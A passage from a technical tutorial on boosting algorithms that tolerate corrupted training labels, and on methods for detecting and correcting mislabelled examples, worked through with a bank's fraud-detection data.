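How much corruption a smooth booster can tolerate depends on the weak learner's advantage. Suppose a weak learner matches the recorded labels on 60% of the weight, an advantage of 0.1. If 20% of the weight is on bad examples and the weak learner matches all of them, it is right on only half of the remaining weight, which is no better than chance. Bad examples must therefore carry less than $2\gamma$ of the weight and make up less than $2\gamma\kappa$ of the data. With $\gamma = \kappa = 0.1$, the limit is 2% of the data.

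Blanc and colleagues state the general result that Servedio's analysis implies. If the weak learner keeps its advantage at a malicious noise rate of $\eta$, the booster can reach an error of $\varepsilon$ at a noise rate proportional to $\eta\varepsilon$. In Servedio's example, cutting the target error from 10% to 1% would raise the cap to 100 times the equal share and cut the tolerable noise from 1% to 0.1%. This guarantee is modest, because with 1% malicious noise the smooth booster guarantees an error of 10%, while the lowest error that any learner can guarantee is about 1%.

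Blanc and colleagues also extended the result to nasty noise, where the adversary reads the whole table before choosing which examples to replace. The cap still limits the weight of the bad examples, but the remaining examples are no longer a random sample, so the weak learner's guarantee may not hold. Their conversion solves this by training on a small random part of a much larger table. The proof requires a table whose size grows with the fourth power of the size of that part, so the result shows only what is possible in principle. Because the guarantee depends on this conversion, a bank that runs SmoothBoost on its whole table does not get it automatically.

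### Other ways to slow the growth of weights

MadaBoost, one of the boosters that the Long-Servedio theorem covers, makes a smaller change to AdaBoost. As Watanabe and Domingo, in *MadaBoost*, define it, an example's weight before rescaling is

$$w_t(x) = D_0(x)\,\min\{1, B_t(x)\},$$

where $D_0(x)$ is its starting weight and $B_t(x)$ is the factor by which AdaBoost would have multiplied it. Misclassified examples all have their starting weight, however wrong the ensemble is about them. The average of $\min\{1, B_t(x)\}$ is never below the training error, so while that error exceeds 10%, no example can have more than ten times its equal share.

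The cap also lets the ratio of an example's current weight to its starting weight serve as a probability, because the ratio never exceeds 1. A bank can draw fresh transactions in each round and keep each one with that probability, instead of reweighting a fixed table.

Watanabe and Domingo could prove convergence only for a version with smaller steps, and only if the weak learners never improve from one round to the next. Servedio gives the resulting limit as $2/(\kappa\gamma^2)$ rounds, or 2,000 for the settings above. Watanabe and Domingo also prove that a version of MadaBoost can be made robust to random label flips. That version learns only from estimated averages, which it can correct for the flip rate. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, because ordinary MadaBoost trains directly on the flipped labels without this correction.

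AveBoost2 averages each example's weight over all rounds so far, including the equal starting weight. In the earlier example of ten transactions, AdaBoost raises the mislabelled one's weight from 0.1 to 0.5 after the first round, and AveBoost2 would use the average, 0.3. Oza's *AveBoost2* compared the two algorithms on nine datasets, with 50 training runs for each result. With 100 decision trees, AveBoost2 was significantly better on two datasets and worse on one. When random errors were added to 10% of the labels, it was better on six and worse on one. With stumps, it hardly helped, possibly because stumps change too little when the weights change.

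A GBDT with logistic loss has no such cap on an example's share of the total gradient, even though no gradient exceeds 1 in size. If 1% of the examples are mislabeled and have gradients of size 0.99, while the rest have gradients of size 0.01, the mislabeled examples contribute half of the total gradient size. The bank could adapt Servedio's stopping rule and end training when the average gradient size falls below 0.1. No example's gradient would then be more than ten times the average size. The proof for SmoothBoost does not cover this adaptation, and the threshold must be much lower when frauds are rare, because with 1% frauds the average gradient size is only about 0.02 before the first tree.

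### Agnostic boosting

Agnostic boosting makes no assumptions about the labels. It aims for an error at most $\varepsilon$ above that of the best classifier in some reference class. In *Optimally-Smooth Adaptive Boosting and Application to Agnostic Learning*, Gavinsky (2003) applied a smooth booster to this problem and achieved an error within a constant factor of the lowest that boosting can achieve in this setting.

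The weak learner's promise has to be weaker too. If $\text{cor}$ is the share of correct predictions minus the share of wrong ones, the usual requirement is

$$\text{cor}(\text{weak learner}) \ge \gamma_0 \cdot \text{cor}(\text{best classifier}) - \varepsilon_0.$$

For example, if $\gamma_0 = 0.2$, $\varepsilon_0 = 0.05$, and the best classifier is wrong 10% of the time, the weak learner may be wrong up to 44.5% of the time.

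da Cunha, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Agnostic Boosting*, found a method that needs close to the minimum amount of data. It runs a version of AdaBoost on the possible relabellings of the training set, filters the results and picks the best on validation data. The number of relabellings doubles with every extra example. da Cunha, Høgsgaard and Paudice (2026), in *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time*, reduced the number of calls to the weak learner to at most about $n^{m_0+3}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $m_0$ is the number that the weak learner needs. This is polynomial in $n$, but with $n = 1{,}000$ and $m_0 = 100$ the bound is about $10^{309}$ calls.

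Agnostic boosting also measures success against the recorded labels, so it gives no protection against one-sided errors.

### Giving up on hopeless examples

A cap stops a mislabeled example's weight from growing, but the example still influences every round. BrownBoost and RobustBoost, two algorithms by Yoav Freund, instead lower the weight again when the example's margin is very negative.

The idea comes from an older algorithm, boost-by-majority, which fixes the number of rounds in advance. For each example, it calculates the probability of a final misclassification if every remaining weak learner is right about the example with probability $\frac{1}{2}+\gamma$. The example's weight is how much this probability depends on whether the next weak learner is right. With ten rounds left, an example with twelve more wrong votes than right ones will be misclassified regardless of the remaining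 votes, so its weight is zero.

BrownBoost replaces the rounds with a continuous time $t$ that runs from 0 to 1. Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund (2014), in *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise*, give the formula for the chance of ending up misclassified, and differentiating it gives the weight of an example with margin $s$,

$$w(s,t) \propto e^{-as}\, e^{-s^2/(2(1-t))}.$$

The first factor grows exponentially for misclassified examples, as in AdaBoost. The second is a bell curve that narrows as the remaining time decreases. The constant $a$ depends on the error goal, the share of examples the booster may leave misclassified. For a goal of 10%, it is about 1.28. The table shows weights relative to that of an example with a margin of zero.

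| Margin | AdaBoost | LogitBoost | BrownBoost, $t = 0.5$ | BrownBoost, $t = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 20.1 | 1.9 | 0.006 | almost 0 |
| −2 | 7.4 | 1.8 | 0.24 | almost 0 |
| −1 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

RobustBoost uses a similar bell curve with a different centre and width. Both algorithms also accept a margin goal, which sets the margin to aim for on the examples that the booster does not give up on. In each round, they solve two equations to find the new weak learner's vote weight and how far to advance the time.

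The error goal is hard to set. On the 21-feature data that Long and Servedio designed, Cheamanunkul and colleagues tried goals two percentage points below and above the true flip rate. With 20% of labels flipped, the lower goal left both algorithms with an error of 34% on the true training labels, while the higher goal reduced it to zero. When the goal is too low, the time hardly advances and the booster gets stuck on examples it should abandon. Cheamanunkul and colleagues therefore suggest starting at zero and raising the goal slightly whenever training stalls.

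With this automatic setting, they trained on 1,600 examples for 200 rounds and measured the error on new, correctly labeled data, averaged over ten runs.

| Labels flipped | AdaBoost | LogitBoost | BrownBoost | RobustBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 23% | 22% | 0% | 1% |
| 20% | 23% | 23% | 3% | 5% |
| 30% | 24% | 24% | 9% | 12% |

These data were designed to make convex losses fail. With 20% of the labels flipped, the error on an easier version with wider margins was 6% for AdaBoost, 4% for LogitBoost and 1–2% for the other two algorithms.

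The differences were smaller still on real data. Cheamanunkul and colleagues classified patches of satellite images and measured the AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. After training on 4,504 examples with 20% of labels flipped, AdaBoost scored 0.968, BrownBoost 0.975 and RobustBoost 0.972. With clean labels, AdaBoost scored higher than the other two, at 0.983 against 0.977 for BrownBoost and 0.976 for RobustBoost. LogitBoost also scored 0.983 with clean labels, although Cheamanunkul and colleagues state that the non-convex boosters, BrownBoost and RobustBoost, beat it in all settings. With 1,126 examples and flipped labels, the gain over AdaBoost was larger, as AdaBoost scored 0.946, BrownBoost 0.961 and RobustBoost 0.966.

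Anyone who wants to use these algorithms today may have to write the code themselves. Su, Zhao and colleagues (2026) left RobustBoost out of their comparison in *ITBoost* because they found no maintained open-source implementation.

### Robust losses for numeric targets

A GBDT user can get a similar effect by changing the loss. Let $u$ be the residual, the target minus the prediction. Squared error, $\frac{1}{2}u^2$, pulls the prediction towards the target with a force of $u$, so a mistyped target pulls without limit. The Huber loss has the same pull up to a threshold $b$ and a constant pull of $b$ beyond it. XGBoost offers a smooth version, the pseudo-Huber loss,

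$$\rho(u) = b^2\left(\sqrt{1+(u/b)^2} - 1\right).$$

Under Tukey's bisquare loss, an example with residual $u$ has a pull of $u\,(1-(u/c)^2)^2$ on the fit when $|u|$ is at most a cutoff $c$, and no pull when $|u|$ is larger. At the usual cutoff of 4.685 times the typical residual, the pull is strongest at about 2.1 times the typical residual, then falls to zero at the cutoff.

In the earlier example, one of ten €0 losses is mistyped as €100, and every tree splits the ten transactions into the same two leaves of five. Squared error raises the predictions for the four other transactions in the mistyped one's leaf to €20. If training starts at the median target, €0, pseudo-Huber loss with $b$ = €1 raises them to only about €0.26. Tukey's loss with a typical residual of €1 leaves them at €0 because the mistyped target has no influence on them.

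The threshold $b$, which XGBoost calls `huber_slope`, must suit the size of the targets. The default of 1 can stop a model from learning when residuals are large, because the second derivative, $(1+(u/b)^2)^{-3/2}$, is then tiny. If ordinary residuals are around €50, a leaf needs about 125,000 rows to reach XGBoost's default minimum for the sum of second derivatives. The bank should set $b$ to about the size of an ordinary residual, or rescale the targets.

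### Why the starting point matters

With squared error or the Huber loss, boosting reaches the right answer from any starting prediction, given enough rounds and trees that can represent it. With Tukey's loss, the result depends on the starting prediction, because examples far from the current predictions have no effect on the next update.

Suppose the booster in the ten-target example starts from the mean, €10, instead of the median. The nine correct targets have residuals of −10 and the mistyped one has a residual of 90. All ten are beyond the cutoff, so no example influences the next tree, and the predictions stay at €10 however many trees the bank adds. If an earlier fault had put the predictions at €98, only the mistyped target would be within the cutoff. Training would move the five predictions in that target's leaf to €100, leave the other five at €98 and treat all nine correct transactions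 as outliers.

The same thing can happen in one region of a table after a bad first fit. If planted records cause the early trees to classify transactions at one shop as legitimate, correctly labelled frauds from that shop will later have very negative margins. A loss that gives almost no weight to such examples then keeps later trees from correcting the error. BrownBoost reduces this risk by starting with a wide bell curve, so few examples lose most of their weight until late in training, but it can still discount the wrong ones if the early weak learners fit a false pattern.

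A related problem is that a poor first fit makes all the residuals large, which inflates any estimate of their typical size. The cutoff may then be so high that bad targets count as ordinary. *Robust XGBoosting for Regression* (Aragón Mladosich and Croux, 2026) addresses both problems with MM-XGBoost, a method that trains in two stages.

1. Start from the median target.
2. Run 50 rounds that minimise a robust measure of the residuals' spread, $\sigma$. It solves $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \rho_1(u_i/\sigma) = 0.2$, where $\rho_1$ is Tukey's loss with the low cutoff of 1.548.
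3. Estimate the typical residual $\sigma_0$ from the result, and keep it fixed.
4. Starting from those predictions, run 50 more rounds that minimise $\sum_i \rho(u_i/\sigma_0)\,\sigma_0^2$, where $\rho$ is Tukey's loss with the higher cutoff of 4.685.

In the first stage, each example contributes a term of at most 0.4, and the terms must average 0.2, so nearly half of the targets could be arbitrarily wrong and $\sigma$ would still stay bounded. The low cutoff also wastes information by ignoring many ordinary examples. The second stage recovers most of that information by using a higher cutoff once the predictions are roughly right.

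### What MM-XGBoost gains and costs

Aragón Mladosich and Croux simulated 700 training examples and 300 clean test examples, 100 times for each setting. They boosted stumps for 100 rounds with XGBoost's default learning rate. In some runs they shifted the targets of randomly chosen training examples by amounts that were occasionally enormous. In others they moved the features far outside their normal range and recomputed the targets from the true formula, so the examples were unusual but correct. In a third set of runs they combined both changes.

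The table gives the root-mean-square error, which cannot fall much below 1 because of noise in the test targets. In each cell, the first figure comes from a setting with 10 features and 5% of examples altered, and the second from one with 100 features and 20% altered.

| Method | Clean data | Shifted targets | Unusual but correct | Unusual and shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1.27 / 1.68 | 1.96 / 12.28 | 2.23 / 3.58 | 2.58 / 4.09 |
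| Pseudo-Huber | 1.28 / 2.71 | 1.29 / 2.37 | 4.91 / 4.90 | 5.45 / 4.82 |
| First stage alone, 100 rounds | 1.57 / 3.61 | 1.58 / 3.57 | 1.54 / 2.78 | 1.56 / 2.77 |
| MM-XGBoost | 1.28 / 1.86 | 1.28 / 1.90 | 1.28 / 1.90 | 1.29 / 1.88 |

MM-XGBoost was almost unaffected by any of the corruption. On clean data it did worse by under 1% in the easier setting and about 11% in the harder one. All the methods started from the median, so a good starting constant was not enough to protect boosting with squared error.

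Pseudo-Huber loss handled shifted targets well in the easier setting, but did worse than squared error when the features were also unusual. The minimum leaf size is a likely reason. Under pseudo-Huber loss, examples with very large residuals have second derivatives near zero, so XGBoost does not put them in a leaf of their own. They share a leaf with ordinary examples and distort those examples' predictions, whereas under squared error they can form a separate leaf.

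Training was up to 100 times faster than with an older pair of methods based on the same ideas, at about the same accuracy. The approach may not transfer to LightGBM, which Aragón Mladosich and Croux found considerably more vulnerable to outliers, even with robust loss functions. The tests were also simulations with smooth formulas and well-behaved noise, while real losses from fraud include many genuine extremes.

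### Robust losses for labels

For classification, a robust loss reduces the influence of labels to which the model assigns very low probability. A well-known example is the generalised cross-entropy loss, $(1-p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the recorded label and $q$ lies between 0 and 1. Its gradient has size $p^q(1-p)$, compared with $1-p$ for logistic loss. If the model gives a recorded label a probability of 0.01, the gradient size is 0.99 for logistic loss but only 0.04 for this loss with $q = 0.7$.

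Robust-GBDT, which Luo, Quan and Xu published in 2025 for noisy and imbalanced data, belongs to this family. Su and colleagues describe it as an extension of non-convex robust losses to gradient-boosted trees. The second derivatives of non-convex losses are negative in places, so the denominator of the leaf formula can get close to zero and make a step very large, unless a minimum such as XGBoost's rules out the leaf.

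Mazuelas and Álvarez compared the methods at default settings and found that Robust-GBDT lost less accuracy than AdaBoost as the noise grew. But it was three points less accurate on clean labels and did clearly better only when 20% of labels were randomly flipped, with an error of about 25% against AdaBoost's 27%. Tuning might narrow the gap on clean data. On these figures, a bank with 2% or 3% wrong labels would probably get less accurate predictions from Robust-GBDT than from AdaBoost.

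### Trust scores

ITBoost tries to separate mislabelled examples from difficult ones by tracking how their residuals change over the rounds. Su and colleagues expect the residuals of a difficult but correctly labelled example to follow a regular pattern, and those of a mislabelled example to change sign erratically.

1. Compute each example's negative gradient $g_i$.
2. Add its sign to the example's history, as a 1 or a 0.
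3. Measure how hard the history is to compress, using Lempel-Ziv complexity, and rescale the results so that they run from 0 for the simplest history to 1 for the most complex. Call this $\bar{C}_i$.
4. Give the example the weight $w_i = |g_i|\,e^{-\bar{C}_i}$.
5. Fit the next tree to the gradients by weighted least squares.

In five-fold cross-validation on five datasets with default settings, ITBoost averaged 93.4% accuracy on the original labels, against 86.7% for CatBoost, the best of the other boosters. When label and feature noise was added to one dataset, Jasmine, ITBoost reportedly stayed accurate at noise levels that badly hurt the other methods. Training ITBoost on Jasmine took 14.3 seconds, compared with 0.2 for LightGBM, because the computation needed to measure the histories grows with the square of the number of rounds.

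The published formulas give reasons to doubt that the trust score explains these results. Under logistic loss, which the paper's theory assumes, the negative gradient is $1-p$ for a fraud label and $-p$ for a legitimate one, where $p$ is the predicted fraud probability. Its sign never changes for a given example, so every history is a string of identical symbols. All the histories are then equally complex, and the rescaling in step 3 divides zero by zero. The method needs a loss such as squared error, under which the sign changes when a score overshoots its label.

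The penalty is also mild. The trust term cannot reduce a weight below 37% of its full value, while the factor $|g_i|$ increases the weight of badly fitted examples. Suppose a leaf has nine correctly labelled frauds with negative gradients of 0.1 and one mislabelled fraud with −0.9. Ordinary least squares gives the leaf a value of zero, so the predictions don't change. Even with full trust in the nine and the lowest possible trust in the tenth, ITBoost's weights give a value of −0.17, which moves all ten predictions towards "legitimate".

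In a case study on the Jasmine dataset with 20% noise, the weight of noisy examples started high and fell steeply. That fits the theory, but a weight also falls when the model fits the wrong label, because the gradient shrinks. The large gains on the original data are also hard to explain, since a defence against wrong labels should help least there. A bank should reproduce the result on its own data, with checked test labels, before relying on the method.

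Su and colleagues exclude systematic and adversarial errors from their claims. Such errors produce regular histories, much like those of difficult but correct examples.

### Rare but correct examples

The common objection to all these methods is that they limit the influence of rare but correct examples as well as wrong ones. A cap of ten times the equal share limits any 1% of the data to 10% of the weight, whether those examples are corrupted or are correctly labeled frauds. If they are frauds, a weak learner could label every transaction legitimate in every round and still be right on 90% of the weight. SmoothBoost's guarantee permits this because it allows errors on a share $\kappa$ of the examples and does not restrict which ones. BrownBoost with an error goal of 2% could likewise misclassify every fraud and stay within its goal.

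Losses designed to resist label errors have a similar problem at the start of training. If 1% of transactions are frauds, the starting fraud probability is 0.01, so these losses treat every recorded fraud as a probable mistake. Under logistic loss, a leaf's score rises if more than 1% of its transactions are frauds. Under generalised cross-entropy with $q = 0.7$, it rises only if more than about 20% are, so the score of a leaf with 10% frauds, ten times the usual rate, would fall. Giving the two classes equal total weight removes this problem by raising the starting probability to 0.5, but it also multiplies the weight of any legitimate payment mislabelled as fraud.

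The simulations of MM-XGBoost contain the most direct evidence. When 5% of the training examples were unusual but correct, its error was 1.28, the same as with no unusual examples. This suggests that the method learned almost nothing from the unusual examples, whose targets were far beyond its cutoff. The test set contained only ordinary examples, so ignoring the unusual ones did not increase the measured error. On a test set with similar unusual examples, MM-XGBoost might have done much worse than a model trained with squared error.

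Most other tests of these methods provide little evidence about rare classes. Su and colleagues tested ITBoost on card transactions after discarding most of the legitimate payments to balance the classes, so its 97.3% accuracy does not show how it treats frauds at their natural rate. Mazuelas and Álvarez reported overall error, which can hide the loss of a small class. Cheamanunkul and colleagues flipped only negative labels in a set of photographs, and BrownBoost's AUC was 0.9995 against AdaBoost's 0.9991. But faces, the minority class, made up a third of the examples, and the task was so easy that the noise had little effect.

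The objection is therefore sound in principle, though these experiments neither confirm nor rule out serious damage to rare classes. It is weaker for rare examples that resemble one another than for a single fraud of a new type. If a tree gives 30 similar frauds a leaf of their own, their weighted average gradient still points towards fraud, even if each weight is small. Low weights mainly make the tree less likely to create that leaf.

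A bank can reduce the risk by applying the limit only to labels that nobody has checked. With a custom loss, it can use logistic loss for transactions whose labels an investigator has confirmed and a robust loss for the rest. It should then train one model with the limit and one without, and compare the share of frauds each catches in several small, verified groups, such as frauds at new shops or of unusually large amounts. A gain in overall accuracy does not make up for missing the frauds in such a group if they cost the most.

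### Matching the method to the corruption

| Likely corruption | Reasonable first choice | Main thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| Random label flips, trees with large leaves | Ordinary GBDT with early stopping | Whether a robust loss gains more than it costs on clean labels |
| Random label flips, stumps or another linear model | BrownBoost or RobustBoost, with an error goal slightly above the flip rate | Frauds caught, if they are rarer than the error goal |
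| Mistyped numeric targets | Pseudo-Huber loss, starting from the median | The threshold $b$ |
| Wrong targets on rows with unusual features | MM-XGBoost | Errors on genuine extreme cases |
| A small number of planted records without a common pattern | A smooth booster, or a GBDT with a strong leaf penalty | Whether the cap also silences a rare class |
| One-sided errors, targeted flips in one region, backdoors | Correcting or removing the labels | Where the records came from |

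None of the methods above is a good defence in the last case, because the bad examples agree with one another. Once the model has learned that small frauds are "legitimate", the wrong labels have positive margins and look ordinary, while the few correctly reported small frauds look suspicious. The same problem arises with a backdoor. If the planted records share a pattern that no genuine record has, a tree can put them in a leaf where every label is the attacker's. Dividing their weights by ten does not change the average label in that leaf. It only makes the model learn the pattern more slowly, which a penalty on small leaves does more simply.

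## Finding and correcting corrupted examples

Sanitisation means finding corrupted training examples and then removing, relabelling or down-weighting them. George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, surveyed more than two dozen detectors and found that most train a model and look for examples whose recorded labels it predicts badly. The detectors below run roughly from the simplest to the most elaborate.

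### High loss under cross-validation

1. Split the training data into five parts, keeping all transactions from one card together.
2. Train a booster on four parts and use it to predict the labels in the fifth.
3. Repeat until every transaction has a prediction from a booster that did not train on it.
4. Sort the transactions by their loss, highest first, and check the top of the list.

The third step matters because a booster can fit the errors it trains on. In the earlier example of ten losses, a booster that isolates the transaction with the mistyped target eventually predicts €100 for it, so its loss is zero and it looks ordinary. A booster trained without that transaction predicts about €0, and the €100 error stands out. Boosters can also fit wrong class labels, as XGBoost gradually did in the experiments by Eisenbürger and colleagues.

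A correctly labelled example can also have a high loss. Suppose 1,000 near-identical purchases include ten genuine frauds. The best possible model gives each purchase a fraud probability of 1%, so the ten correctly labelled frauds each have a loss of 4.6 and go to the top of a list sorted by loss. Ranking recorded frauds and recorded legitimate payments separately at least stops one class from filling the whole list.

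### Disagreement with nearest neighbours

An older detector compares each example's label with the labels of the most similar examples. George and colleagues trace it to work by Wilson in 1972 and Tomek in 1976. If a transaction is labelled "legitimate" but four of its five nearest neighbours are labelled "fraud", the detector flags it. The transaction doesn't count as its own neighbour, for the same reason that cross-validation leaves it out of training.

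This needs no booster, but someone has to define "similar". The bank should first rescale the features, because in raw units a difference of €100 in the amount outweighs a difference of 20 hours since the last purchase. Irrelevant features also add to the distance and can hide the real neighbours. The bank can instead use a booster and measure similarity by how often two transactions land in the same leaf. Brophy and colleagues note that similarity based on trees can work better than ordinary nearest neighbours, particularly with many features. The trees should again come from a booster that did not train on the transaction being checked, because that transaction could otherwise have helped to create the leaf it lands in.

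Rare examples are a problem here too. The first fraud of a new type has only legitimate neighbours, and the detector will flag it.

### Weights that stay high across rounds

AdaBoost's example weights can also be used to score how suspect each example is. George and colleagues list a 2003 detector by Verbaeten and Van Assche that uses the weights directly.

Averaging each example's weight over many rounds is safer than using its final weight. In the hand-worked example of ten transactions, the mislabelled one has nine times the weight of any other in round 2, but less than twice the weight of the next heaviest in rounds 3 and 4. Its average over rounds 2 to 4 is still three times that of any other. On most data, the number of rounds also needs a limit, because the ensemble may fit the wrong labels in a long run.

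A GBDT has no example weights of this kind, but gradients and margins can be used instead. Eisenbürger and colleagues tested a detector that records each example's largest gradient over recent rounds. On Covertype, the gradients of mislabelled examples were about 1.5 times as large as those of clean ones by round ten, which is a useful difference, but the two groups still overlapped considerably. They also adapted area under the margin (AUM), which averages an example's margin over several rounds and flags the example if the average is negative. An example with margins of −2, −3, −1 and +1 has an average of −1.25, so AUM flags it even though the model fits its label by the last round.

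Some boosting algorithms look for mislabeled examples during training and adjust their weights. *A noise-detection based AdaBoost algorithm for mislabeled data* (Cao, Kwong and Wang, 2012) describes a version of AdaBoost that runs a detector in every round, using either nearest neighbours or a statistical clustering method. It updates the weights of examples that look clean as AdaBoost does, but reverses the rule for suspected errors, raising an example's weight when the weak learner agrees with the recorded label and lowering it when the learner disagrees.

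If the detector correctly marks the tenth transaction in the hand-worked example as mislabelled, the first weak learner counts as right about all ten and the booster has no errors left to correct. But if the detector marks a correctly labelled fraud, the booster tries to classify that fraud as legitimate. The method amounts to automatic relabelling and depends just as heavily on the detector. Cao and colleagues report that the method clearly beat most other boosters on 13 two-class datasets when noise was high, and that the results varied with the choice of detector.

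### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) starts from the same cross-validated predictions but sets a separate threshold for each class. The threshold $t_j$ is the model's average predicted probability for class $j$ over the examples labelled $j$. An example labelled $i$ counts as a probable member of class $j$ if its predicted probability for $j$ is at least $t_j$. If it meets the thresholds for several classes, it counts only towards the one with the highest predicted probability.

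Suppose the bank's recorded frauds have an average 0.40 probability of being fraud, and its recorded legitimate payments have an average 0.99 probability of being legitimate.

- A payment labelled "legitimate" with a fraud probability of 0.45 is suspicious, because 0.45 is above 0.40. The model still slightly favours "legitimate", so a rule that compares the label with the predicted class would miss it.
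- A payment labelled "fraud" with a fraud probability of 0.05 is not suspicious, because its probability of being legitimate is 0.95, which is below 0.99. The simpler rule would flag it.

The thresholds therefore protect a rare class that the model predicts with little confidence. The method also estimates how many labels of each class are wrong. It removes the suspect examples, then increases the weight of the remaining ones to compensate. If it estimates that the table had 100 frauds and that 80 of them had the right label, each of the 80 gets a weight of 1.25.

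The estimate assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class. This assumption fails if cardholders overlook small frauds more often than large ones. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) adds that inaccurate probabilities cause two kinds of mistake. The probability of the true class can fall below its threshold, so the method misses the error, or the probability of a wrong class can rise above that class's threshold.

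These mistakes can be large. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compares confident learning with a full review of 40,000 scanned documents, in which reviewers found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8%. Confident learning estimated that 2.0% to 6.0% of the labels were wrong, depending on the model, and at its default settings it found less than a quarter of those the reviewers found. Flagging every label that differed from the model's prediction found 23% to 38% of them, and about half or fewer of the flags were right. These models classified images, so the figures may not carry over to boosted trees, but they give a bank good reason to check a random sample by hand before reporting such an estimate as its error rate.

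### Influence scores

An influence score measures how much a training example helps or harms the predictions for other examples. The bank needs a set of transactions with checked labels so it can look for training examples that increase the loss on that set.

BoostIn, the method that Brophy and colleagues developed for GBDT, goes through the trees one at a time. If the training example $i$ and the checked example $e$ are in different leaves, that tree adds nothing. If they share a leaf, BoostIn calculates how much $i$ moved the leaf's value and whether this brought the prediction for $e$ closer to its label. The score is the sum over all the trees where they meet:

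$$I(i,e) = \sum_{t\,:\,i,e \text{ share a leaf}} g_e \cdot \eta\,\frac{g_i + h_i\theta}{\sum_{j \in \text{leaf}} h_j + \lambda}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the leaf's value before shrinkage, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is the penalty, and $g$ and $h$ are the first and second derivatives of the loss. All of them refer to tree $t$, and $g_e$ is computed from the prediction just after that tree. A positive score means that $i$ reduces the loss on $e$.

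In the earlier leaf of 20 transactions, the table lists one of the 12 frauds as legitimate. The leaf's value is 9/2.8 = 3.21 before shrinkage, and the fraud probability after the first tree is 22.6%. For a checked fraud in that leaf, each correctly labelled training fraud scores about +0.051 and the mislabelled one scores −0.032. The eight legitimate payments in the leaf also score −0.032, because this tree does not distinguish them from the mislabelled fraud. Only later trees that separate the legitimate payments from the frauds can expose the wrong label. The bank should therefore add up the scores over all trees and many checked examples before sorting them.

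BoostIn ignores the cascade effect, which makes it fast. On a table of 30,000 credit customers, it took 0.2 seconds to score all training examples against one test example. Retraining without each example in turn took 54 minutes, and LeafInfluence took more than nine hours.

### How the detectors compare

Brophy and colleagues tested detection on 22 datasets with four GBDT libraries: LightGBM, XGBoost, CatBoost and scikit-learn. They corrupted 40% of the training labels at random, trained the models and ranked the training examples by each method. They inspected the most suspicious 5%, 10% and so on up to 30% of the data and counted the corrupted labels. As a baseline, they ranked the examples by training loss.

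BoostIn and a shortcut version of LeafInfluence ranked slightly ahead of the plain loss, but all three found similar numbers of corrupted labels. The main comparison used the 13 smaller datasets, and the trends were much the same on all 22.

The influence methods also had an advantage over the loss ranking, because their scores came from a tenth of the test examples, whose labels were intact, while the loss ranking used only the corrupted training data. The high error rate also limited how much the methods could differ. With 40% of labels wrong, random inspection finds an error in 40% of rows, so a perfect ranking can find errors at only 2.5 times that rate. If 2% of labels were wrong, a perfect ranking could do up to 50 times as well as random inspection, and the gaps between methods might be quite different.

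Sharchilev and colleagues had found much the same with CatBoost in 2018. They flipped between 3,500 and 4,000 training labels in each of three datasets and sorted the examples by their average influence on the test set. The best detector by AUC was the model's predicted probability for the opposite label, and all versions of their influence scores came close to it. With two classes, sorting by that probability gives the same order as sorting by loss, so a simple ranking was hard to beat in both studies.

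Influence scores have a clearer advantage when the bank wants to know why one decision went wrong. Sharchilev and colleagues picked the 50 test examples whose loss had risen most after the flips. For each one, they removed the most harmful training examples in batches of 50 and retrained. Their methods reduced the loss on the chosen example far more than the competing detectors did. On two of the three datasets, the versions that ignored most of the cascade improved the chosen prediction but made predictions on the rest of the test set worse, so the bank should check overall performance after this kind of removal. The bank can reasonably use a loss ranking to scan a whole table and BoostIn to investigate a particular complaint.

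Published detection accuracies need careful interpretation. On Covertype with 10% of labels wrong, the four detectors tested by Eisenbürger and colleagues correctly classified 77% to 83% of the examples as clean or mislabeled, whereas a detector that never flags anything would be correct for 90%. On Adult, a census dataset, they report accuracies above 98% for AUM. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the method, which flags an example when the model predicts a different class from its label. The model's test accuracy on that dataset was only 86%, so the method should also have flagged more than one in ten correct labels.

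All these tests used artificial errors. George and colleagues used 19 tables and text collections to compare artificial errors with errors from imperfect labelling rules, such as those a bank might write to label transactions automatically. Errors from rules were harder to clean up, and a detector's results on randomly flipped labels did not predict its results on errors from rules. No detector was consistently best. Detectors based on a linear model generally led to better classifiers than those based on gradient boosting, so a bank that uses boosting for its final model can use a different kind of model to look for errors.

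### Removing, relabelling or reviewing

Suppose a table has 10,000 examples, 500 of them with flipped labels. A detector flags 1,500 examples, including 400 of the mislabeled ones. The other 1,100 flagged examples have correct labels.

| Treatment of the flagged examples | Examples left | Wrong labels left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 500 | 5.0% |
| Remove them | 8,500 | 100 | 1.2% |
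| Reverse their labels automatically | 10,000 | 1,200 | 12.0% |
| Have people review and correct them | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% |

Automatic relabelling corrects 400 labels and corrupts 1,100, which more than doubles the error rate. With two classes, it helps only if more than half of the flags are right, and here 27% are. Removal can work with much less accurate flags, because it lowers the share of wrong labels whenever errors are more common among the flagged examples than in the whole table.

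Removal still discards 1,100 correct examples, and they are not a random selection. If the table has 200 correctly labelled frauds and the detector flags 150 of them, only 50 remain for training, even though the share of wrong labels has fallen. In George and colleagues' benchmark, detectors tended to filter out the minority class more heavily. Filtering each class separately made little difference to the final models, so it is not a reliable fix.

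Human review neither discards correct examples nor corrupts them. At three minutes each, the 1,500 reviews take 75 hours. If the reviewers make mistakes on 5% of them, they leave 75 more wrong labels, bringing the total to 1.75% of labels, still well below the original 5%. Reviewers should not see the recorded label or the detector's score, because either could sway them.

If the bank can't review everything, it can treat only the most suspicious examples. If 240 of the top 300 have flipped labels, reversing all 300 labels leaves 320 wrong, or 3.2%, while removing all 300 examples leaves 2.7% wrong. Eisenbürger and colleagues found that treating fewer examples than the estimated number of errors usually worked best.

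Their results also show that cleaning can make a model worse. The table gives XGBoost's accuracy on clean test labels after training with 30% pair noise. The figures for removal and relabelling are from the best of the four detectors.

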